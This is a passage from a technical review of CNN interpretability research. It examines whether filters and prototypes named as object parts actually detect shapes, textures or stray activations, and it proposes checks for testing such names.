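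A network could produce these results without filters for shape. If a filter for fur responds all over a cat, its feature map already has the cat's silhouette, which a read-out can copy. When the team tested the read-outs on repainted photographs, the ImageNet network's scores fell to 45.7% for separating object from background and 8.5% for identifying the category. A network trained on repainted images scored 60.3% and 26.4%. The ImageNet network was not trained on such images, which may explain some of the drop, but the result suggests that it finds a cat's outline in an ordinary photograph largely by detecting where the fur ends.

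The team then tried to connect the two experiments. They ranked the units in the last stage by how much information they shared across shape pairs or texture pairs, and set the top 300 to zero without retraining the read-outs:

| Units removed | ImageNet network: object or background | ImageNet network: category | Repainted-image network: object or background | Repainted-image network: category |
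|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 50.9% | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| Shape | 61.6% | 38.0% | 58.6% | 25.8% |
| Texture | 66.3% | 37.6% | 55.0% | 27.9% |
| Remainder | 62.9% | 40.0% | 62.3% | 30.1% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the network trained on repainted images relies more on its shape units, because removing them harmed it more. The evidence is weak, since removing texture units damaged that network's outlines more than removing shape units did. The starting scores also match a one-layer read-out for the ImageNet network but a three-layer read-out for the network trained on repainted images, so the losses may not be comparable. The clearest pattern is that removing 300 units hurts performance, whichever list they come from.

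The reverse experiment, in which the researchers kept only the top units and trained new read-outs on them, gave a clearer result. The texture units were more useful in the ImageNet network, and the shape units were more useful in the network trained on repainted images.

### Strong responses and weak ones

A single feature map might also carry both kinds of information. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, argue that the strongest responses in a map encode structure, while the weaker ones mostly encode texture. To separate them, they keep the strongest responses in each map, up to a fixed percentage, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 20% of a 13 by 13 map leaves about 34 of its 169 positions.

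Their first test uses texture synthesis, in which a program adjusts an image until the pairwise sums of its VGG-16 responses, as used in style transfer, match those of a photograph. Images made with all the responses kept pieces of the photograph's structure, but much of that structure disappeared when the program left out the strongest responses, and the images looked more like plain texture. The team also synthesised images to match the responses themselves, position by position. The strongest responses reproduced the broad layout of the scene with little detail, and the weaker ones produced small-scale textures.

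These results are pictures without measurements, so a viewer must judge what counts as structure. The strongest responses may also come from the highest-contrast edges, and an image without those edges would look flatter and more uniform whatever the filters detect.

In the second test, Li and colleagues applied the same operation to AlexNet and VGG-16, without retraining them, and tested them on images with conflicting shape and texture. Keeping only the top 10% or 20% of responses raised the networks' shape bias to about the level of the best vision transformers in the comparison or higher, but the results varied widely between the 16 categories.

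But shape bias could rise even if strong and weak responses encoded the same things. Suppose a filter for wrinkled skin responds with a strength of 1 at all 169 positions, and a filter for cats' ears responds at only four. Keeping only 34 positions in each map cuts the skin filter's total response from 169 to 34 but leaves the ear filter's total unchanged. The ear filter's share of the response rises because the texture covers more of the image, including the background in these conflict images.

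Accuracy on repainted images is a better guide, since a network cannot raise it merely by giving fewer texture answers. The team trained ResNet-18 on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with and without a layer that kept only the top 20% of responses. With the layer, accuracy on repainted test images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% for one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% for the other, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by about two points. In a third version, the team replaced the surviving responses in each map with their average, which preserved their positions but only one overall strength. This version scored 56.8% and 53.1% on repainted images, no worse than the ordinary network. The positions of the strong responses therefore matter more for these images than their exact values.

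If Li and colleagues are right, methods that examine only strong responses will tend to overcount parts and undercount textures. This bias would affect Network Dissection, the annotators' judgements in the 105-part study and the masked maps of the interpretable CNN. It would also be consistent with the shift in Network Dissection's labels towards colours and textures at looser thresholds.

The implication is indirect, though, because Network Dissection ranks responses across a whole collection of images, while Li and colleagues rank them within each map. A filter for stripes responds most strongly to stripes under either ranking.

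### Tracing a car filter through its weights

The weights show which earlier filters make a filter respond. Olah and colleagues examined these weights in GoogLeNet, where a filter in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, responds to cars. Its connection to each filter in the layer below is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Window filters excite the car filter when they respond near the top of the grid, and wheel filters when they respond near the bottom.

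The arrangement matters because the weights depend on position. In a grid of five rows, for example, the weights for windows could be +1 in the top two rows, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom two, with the reverse for wheels. A car with three windows in the top two rows and two wheels in the bottom two produces a sum of 5. The same car upside down produces −5, which the network replaces with zero. If all the weights were +1, the sum would be 5 for both cars, and also for the same windows and wheels scattered across the grid.

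Photographs rarely distinguish these two filters, since nearly all cars are the right way up. A synthesised picture might show wheels below windows, but it can also mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues' doughnut showed. The weights apply to every image, including untested ones. They also distinguish parts from textures, which overlap scores cannot do. A texture has much the same statistics everywhere, so a texture filter gains little from weights that favour one kind of input at the top and another at the bottom.

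The same article describes filters for dogs' heads. Over three layers, GoogLeNet has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later filter responds to both. Some filters for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues say they were somewhat surprised, because the network could have learned the much simpler solution of responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a test of what the network uses. After the team removed the filter for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

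Interpreting the weights depends on labelling the filters they connect correctly. If the "wheel" filter responds to any dark disc, the car filter detects dark discs below something that resembles glass. That would still be an arrangement of shapes, though not necessarily of parts. The published grids also combine two successive sets of weights and ignore the step between them, where the network replaces negative values with zero. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

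The slides raise a similar doubt about one of the dog filters. It could detect snouts, with a large receptive field, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah answers with a synthesised image that shows a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. Such an image cannot settle the question alone, and the weights from the earlier eye and snout filters would be better evidence.

Very few parts have this kind of support. The article gives three examples, the most thorough of which is about curves. The team rebuilt the curve detectors by hand, setting the weights of hundreds of filters over five layers, and the copies behaved much like the originals. But a curve is local shape, so this result isn't evidence for either parts or textures. According to the slides, the team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including around 80% of those in the early layers.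 Most of the neurons they didn't understand are therefore in the higher layers, where filters for parts ought to be most common.

### Why some filters are mixed

Tracing becomes much harder in the layer after the car filter, because the network spreads its response to cars over several filters that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues, who had expected to find another car filter there, call this spreading "superposition" and suggest that it lets a network represent more patterns than it has filters.

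As a simplified example, suppose one filter responds to poodles and cars, and another to beagles and cars. If only one is active, the photograph probably shows a dog. If both are equally active, it probably shows a car. The layer above these filters can distinguish the two cases as long as poodles and beagles seldom appear together. A search for single filters that match "car" would find one in mixed4c and perhaps none in the layer after it, although that layer still contains the information.

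Some filters that showed no consistent pattern in the 105-part study may be mixtures of this kind, so a low count of part filters is poor evidence that a layer has no information about parts. Mixing also limits how far anyone can trace weights, because a connection between two filters with five meanings each could have 25 interpretations.

### Splitting responses into features

If a layer stores patterns as combinations of filters, an algorithm might be able to find the combinations. Random mixtures won't do, as Zhou and colleagues' rotation test showed, so most recent attempts train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes $x$, the responses of all the filters at one position, and re-expresses them as a much longer list of features $z$:

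$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while most features are zero at any one position. Ideally, each feature then represents one pattern.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers of GoogLeNet. One filter in these layers responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a feature for boundaries in general and another for furry boundaries at the same angle, so the original filter had combined local shape with texture. Gorton checked features against images from ten levels of response, not just the strongest. However, these are early layers, and the paper does not try to establish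 how typical its examples are.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, went on to examine layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found features including animal body parts, animals in particular poses or positions, colours and individual dog breeds. In one chain of connected features, detectors for animals facing left and right lead to a detector for animal faces, which leads to two features for dogs' legs and one for fluffy white fur. Parts and textures thus appear in the same layer. The paper gives no counts, so it cannot show which is more common.

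Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, splitting one filter at a time. They looked for filters near the end of ResNet-50 that matter to two classes but depend on different earlier filters for each. One such filter responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They replaced each mixed filter with two copies, deleted from each copy the connections that mainly served the other class, and added a third filter to correct for the connections both copies kept. This leaves the network's output unchanged. On average, the copy meant for a class responded to images of that class at 114% or 125% of the original filter's strength, while the other copy's response was slightly negative.

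This is good evidence that such filters combine separate patterns. But Hesse and colleagues identify the patterns by class, so "cauliflower" could mean the bumpy texture of the surface or the rounded shape of the whole head.

Aircraft make a better test for parts because they have many rigid, named components. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features that seemed easy to interpret and examined the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. The main themes of these patches included landing gear, cockpits, passenger windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

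Even these hand-picked features were imperfect part detectors. One landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s, so it may represent the underside of that aircraft better than it represents landing gear. Two features responded mainly to passenger windows, which are parts of an aircraft but also form a regular row. A filter could detect that row as a texture without responding to the shape of any one window.

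Sharma also tested whether the classifier relied on what the features detected. Blurring a three-by-three block of positions around a feature's strongest response, which covered nearly a fifth of the image, changed the predicted family in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a randomly placed block. Setting the feature to zero at every position never changed the prediction, and it lowered the correct family's score by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.503 for blurring. Blurring removes everything in the region, but the autoencoder divides the layer's information among 8,192 features, so other features could still carry evidence of the same part. Sharma suggests removing related features in groups, which would show whether the classifier depends on landing gear even though it doesn't depend on any single landing-gear feature.

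## What follows when a texture or stray activation is named as a part

Once a filter has a name such as "landing gear" or "torso", people can use that name to explain a network's predictions. If the name is wrong, they will mispredict the network's mistakes, even when every number in the explanation is correct.

### How a name enters an explanation

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, built explanations from the filters of interpretable CNNs. They wanted to describe predictions in statements such as "a head filter contributes 2.32%". For one photograph, they approximate the network's score $y$ for a category as

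$$y \approx \sum_d g_d\,x_d + b$$

Here $x_d$ is the total response of filter $d$ scaled by its average response, $g_d$ measures how much the score rises when that response increases, and $b$ is a constant. The product $g_d\,x_d$ is the filter's contribution. The weights $g_d$ differ between photographs because the classifying layers replace negative values with zero, which blocks different responses in each photograph.

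A decision tree summarises these weights. To build a tree for birds, for example, the method starts with a separate set of weights for each training photograph, then repeatedly merges the photographs into groups that share one set. One group might contain standing birds, for which "head" filters matter most, and another flying birds, for which "wing" filters do. For VGG-16, the finished trees had an average of four or five groups at the broadest level. To explain a new prediction, the method finds the group whose weights fit best and lists what each filter contributed.

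The team then named every filter after one part and added up the contributions of filters with the same name. For the ILSVRC animals, they chose the names by hand. For the animals in Pascal VOC Part, they gave each filter the name of the major part closest to the regions where it responded. For the CUB200-2011 birds, the only choices were breast, forehead, nape and tail. The automatic naming has no option for a texture, background or no pattern, so a filter that responds to the branch under a bird would still count as a breast or tail filter.

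Suppose that the filters named "torso" contribute 8 to the score for "sheep", those named "head" contribute 6 and those named "legs" contribute 2. The explanation would attribute half of this total to the torso. If the "torso" filters respond to fleece, the 8 is still correct, but the network has not necessarily detected a torso. The same filters could contribute little for a shorn sheep whose torso is fully visible, and about 8 for a sheepskin rug.

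Zhang and colleagues checked the estimated contributions by removing the responses of all the filters assigned to a part and measuring the change in the score. On the birds, the estimates from the broadest groups differed from the measured changes by an average of 1.3% of the typical score. But this check removes the same filters whatever they are called, so the errors would be the same if the four sets of filters had different names.

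The estimates of individual filters' contributions were less accurate. On a version of IoU that compares estimated with actual contributions, the broadest groups in VGG-16 scored between 0.21 and 0.23. More detailed groups scored higher but are harder for a person to read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, without part labels in training, their loss only roughly ties each filter to a part, and that a filter may respond incorrectly in a few difficult images. Responding to fleece in every image would be a different kind of error, because the filter's responses would look correct in every ordinary photograph of a sheep.

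### Two forecasts for one zebra filter

Imagine a filter in a zebra classifier that responds only on the flank. It passes an overlap test against outlined body parts, so researchers name it "torso". It could detect the form of the torso, the stripes, or only the two together. These invented responses show how four kinds of photograph would distinguish the possibilities:

| Photograph | Detects torso form | Detects stripes | Needs both |
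|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zebra | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zebra with a plain coat | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Striped sofa | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Plain sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap test used only ordinary zebras, which would produce the same response in a filter that detects torsos, one that detects stripes, and one that needs both. A torso filter should still respond to a zebra with a plain coat, and a stripe filter should respond to a striped sofa. Testing the plain-coated zebra alone is not enough, because a low response could mean either that the filter detects stripes or that it needs both stripes and a torso.

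The name matters to an ecologist who uses the network to count zebras in photographs from automatic cameras. If she is told that the filter detects torsos, she would expect the network to miss zebras when tall grass hides their bodies, but not to have much trouble with mud. She might therefore raise the cameras. If the filter detects stripes, however, the network may find zebras in tall grass from a small patch of visible coat. It may instead miss muddy zebras and count the shadows of a slatted fence as a zebra, and raising the cameras would fix neither problem.

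Checking the explanation for the fence photograph wouldn't expose the mistake either. The interpretable CNN's mask would turn the response to the shadows into one compact blob, and the explanation would again list the torso as evidence, so the network would appear to have found an animal.

Naming a stray activation as a part leads to a different error. Suppose a filter responds to no recurring pattern, but its strongest responses happen to fall closest to the nape in a set of bird photographs. The automatic procedure would name it "nape". The filter could still contribute to a prediction, but hiding the nape would have no predictable effect on that contribution, so the explanation would provide no reliable forecast.

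### Lipstick without the mouth

A face classifier showed a similar gap between a name and what the network used. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained an AlexNet to recognise 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. People would expect the network's "wearing lipstick" output to depend on the mouth, but its score barely changed when the team altered the mouths in two photographs. Zhang and Zhu suggest that the network used features of the eyes.

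Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem, because the network's error rate for lipstick was 8.1%, below its average of 11.1% over all attributes. The test photographs probably shared whatever coincidences the network had learned from the training set. According to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), 99% of the photographs labelled "wearing lipstick" in the face dataset are also labelled "female". Almost any feature that distinguishes the women's faces from the men's would therefore help to predict lipstick.

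Two altered photographs only demonstrate the problem, but the team also looked for such problems across all the attributes. They identified the first-layer responses that each attribute's score depended on, then compared them between pairs of attributes. People had used common sense to label 597 pairs as related or unrelated. A large conflict between these labels and the comparison, such as two supposedly unrelated attributes depending on the same responses, suggested that the network had learned a coincidence. Lipstick was among the four attributes with the largest conflicts.

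The conflicts also predicted errors. For the five pairs with the largest conflicts, the network's accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary photographs and 40.2% on photographs with the attribute combinations the method had flagged. When the team instead picked the rarest combinations in the training set, accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 60.4%. Knowing which features the network used therefore predicted its errors better than knowing the training data alone.

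Zhang and colleagues note that a network might use rosy cheeks to infer lipstick, which is not clearly wrong because people often wear both kinds of make-up together. The prediction may be useful, but anyone who thinks it depends on the lips will misjudge how it fails.

### Prototypes that are supposed to be parts

Part-prototype networks make named parts, or at least pictures of parts, the basis of every prediction. Chen and colleagues introduced the first, ProtoPNet, in 2019. It learns a set of prototypes for each class, typically ten, and compares each with every position in the top feature maps. A prototype is a list of numbers, one for each filter in the layer, so it describes a combination of filters. If $z$ is the corresponding list at one position of a new photograph and $p$ is the prototype, their similarity is

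$$s = \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. At a distance of 1 the similarity is about 0.7, and it reaches 4 only when the distance falls below about 0.02. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and adds these up, with positive weights for the prototype's own class and negative ones for the others. Near the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the closest match from a training photograph. It can then justify a prediction by showing two patches side by side, such as the head of the new bird and the head of a training bird.

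The explanation works only if the network matches the two patches for the same reasons that they look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on CUB200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. First, they changed pixels by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice, so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach instead. The network still named the species correctly. Second, they tried to make any of the five best-matching prototypes match a different place in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34.

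Such alterations are a known weakness of neural networks in general, and they don't occur by accident. The second test is closer to ordinary use. The team compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint blocky patterns. The ResNet-18 version was right 80.2% of the time when the test photographs were compressed in the same way, but only 44.8% of the time with the original test photographs. The other species' photographs were identical in both test sets, so the entire loss came from the 100 compressed species. If these species made up half of the test photographs, accuracy on them fell by about 71 percentage points.

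The network had evidently learned to use the compression pattern, which is itself a texture, but its explanations still consisted of matching pieces of birds. A person who saw two heads side by side would have no reason to suspect that compression had led the network to score them as similar.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to repair the network. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% for ResNet-18, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Randomly compressing images of all classes during training reduced the second problem without a similar loss of accuracy, which was 76.3% on the original photographs, but the similarities still changed somewhat with compression. The researchers do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, but they call for caution.

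### Whether prototypes stay on one part

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how often a prototype matches the same part in ordinary photographs. They placed a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the best match and recorded which of 15 labelled bird parts lay inside. A prototype is consistent if some part is inside the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The team also added random noise to the photographs and measured how often the box still contained the same parts, which they call stability. These are the ranges over five underlying networks:

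| Design | Consistent prototypes | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4% | 53.5–64.7% | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

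By this standard, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes did not stay on one part. Huang and colleagues' design does better partly because it trains the top layer to preserve the spatial structure of an earlier one. It also stops prototypes from counting as evidence against other species. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for the wing of one sparrow must not respond to the nearly identical wing of another, which makes it harder to learn wings in general.

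The 80% threshold may make ProtoPNet look worse than it is, since a prototype that lands on the beak in 79% of photographs counts the same as one that lands on no part consistently. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) proposes averaging the percentages instead. It also criticises the fixed box, which can contain a labelled part that has nothing to do with the match. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the box covers about a tenth of the image, so it could easily contain a beak, an eye and a forehead.

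A related problem is that ProtoPNet draws a box around the strongest match, although pixels outside the box can also affect it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), who include several of ProtoPool's designers, tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They altered only the pixels outside the box, in whatever way most reduced the match. ProtoPNet's similarity fell by an average of 23.7%, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

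As a remedy, they hid random rectangles of the training photographs and penalised the network if hiding everything outside a match's box changed the match. The average fall in similarity shrank to 1.7%, and accuracy now fell only from 76.5% to 74.0%. The same remedies helped their own ProtoPool much less, reducing the fall in similarity from 11.2% to 8.4%.

Later work still uses Huang and colleagues' scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports a share of consistent prototypes 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier designs on four networks. *OPAL* (2026) scores 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability, second best on both in its comparison. LucidPPN, the most consistent design in that comparison, may lead because it trains on part outlines generated by another model.

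Huang and colleagues found that more accurate designs generally had more consistent prototypes, and suggested that comparing mismatched parts causes errors. But *OPAL* reports that removing two of its method's mechanisms left accuracy steady while consistency and stability dropped markedly. A network can evidently classify birds well even when its prototypes shift between parts, so its accuracy doesn't guarantee that its explanations refer to stable parts.

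None of these scores distinguishes a part from a texture. A prototype for speckled plumage found only on the breast would be consistent and stable, and changes outside the box might not affect it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) comes closer by altering the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measuring how much the similarity changes. For one prototype from a spotted catbird, the match depended on texture, contrast and shape but not hue, though a person would probably point to the green colour. The paper attributes this to the bird's dotted pattern. For another prototype, a beak, both hue and shape mattered.

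### Checks that separate the readings

The same approach works for a single filter, but changing the texture is only one of several checks that a part name needs. For the zebra filter named "torso", each of these results would rule out a different explanation:

| Check | Informative result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the coat and keep the outline | The response stays high | The filter needs stripes |
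| Scramble pieces of the flank | The response stays high | The filter needs the form of the torso |
| Inspect the full range of responses | Weaker responses are also on torsos | The name fits only the strongest responses |
| Repeat the test on an untrained network | The trained filter scores much higher | The architecture or test procedure produces the score |
| Compare with a fixed position in the image | The filter scores much higher | The usual position of the animal produces the score |
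| Remove the filter | The zebra score falls | The network makes no use of the filter |

The first two checks need a control, because a low response may only show that the altered photograph looks strange. If a plain coat cuts the response by 80%, the researcher should make an equally large change elsewhere in the photograph and compare the effect. For the scrambling check, the pieces must also be wider than several stripes. Smaller pieces would destroy the stripes as well as the form of the body, so a stripe filter would appear to need the torso. If the response persists with large pieces but disappears with small ones, the filter could be detecting local shape, such as the curve where the flank meets the leg.

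Inspecting the full range of responses means sampling photographs at every level, including photographs without zebras. If strong and weak responses need different names, the explanation for each photograph could use the name that fits the strength of the response.

The two comparisons test the score itself. Islam and colleagues' read-outs found objects moderately well even on top of random filters, so a score means little without an untrained network's score for comparison. The fixed-position control replaces the filter's peak with the same point in every photograph. Such a point can score well if the photographs are cropped around the animals, as the calculation for location instability showed. If a filter scores no better than this control, its score is no evidence that it detects anything on the animal.

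Removing the filter is the only one of the six checks that tests what the network uses, and it works best in combination with the others. If removal lowers the "zebra" score by 3 for both an ordinary zebra and a striped sofa, but barely changes it for a plain-coated zebra, the filter contributes evidence of stripes, whatever its name. If removal has no effect on any image, other filters may carry the same information, as Sharma's landing-gear features probably did. The researcher can test this by removing related filters together.

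### When an approximate name is good enough

A part name can be useful even if it misdescribes what a filter detects. Someone who wants to find the torso in a photograph only needs a filter that responds there reliably, whatever the reason. For example, the patterns in the explanatory graph located birds' heads well, although no one had established whether the patterns were shapes or textures.

Approximate names can also help people correct a network. *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2019) describes a method that lets a user direct a trained network to the relevant region of a face. The paper reports a large improvement in accuracy at detecting lipstick, although the result depended on how accurately other software located the facial features. The user needed to know only that lipstick belongs on the mouth,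 not whether the network would detect it by colour, outline or gloss.

The name stops being good enough when the part and the texture no longer appear together. A filter that detects fleece but is named "torso" will locate the torsos of unshorn sheep and fail once they are shorn. An approximate name is therefore safest when new photographs resemble those used to test it, and when people use it to find or sort things rather than to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions.

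It also helps if the user can spot an error. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the flaws in their bird explanations less serious because anyone can see that a stomach isn't a head. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor may rely on the network to point out patterns that people find hard to see. The doctor then has no independent way to tell that a "part" is really a texture or a compression artifact.

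When nobody has carried out the checks, choosing a more careful name takes little effort. "Striped flank" is only one word longer than "torso", and with that name the ecologist would have known to expect trouble with the mud.
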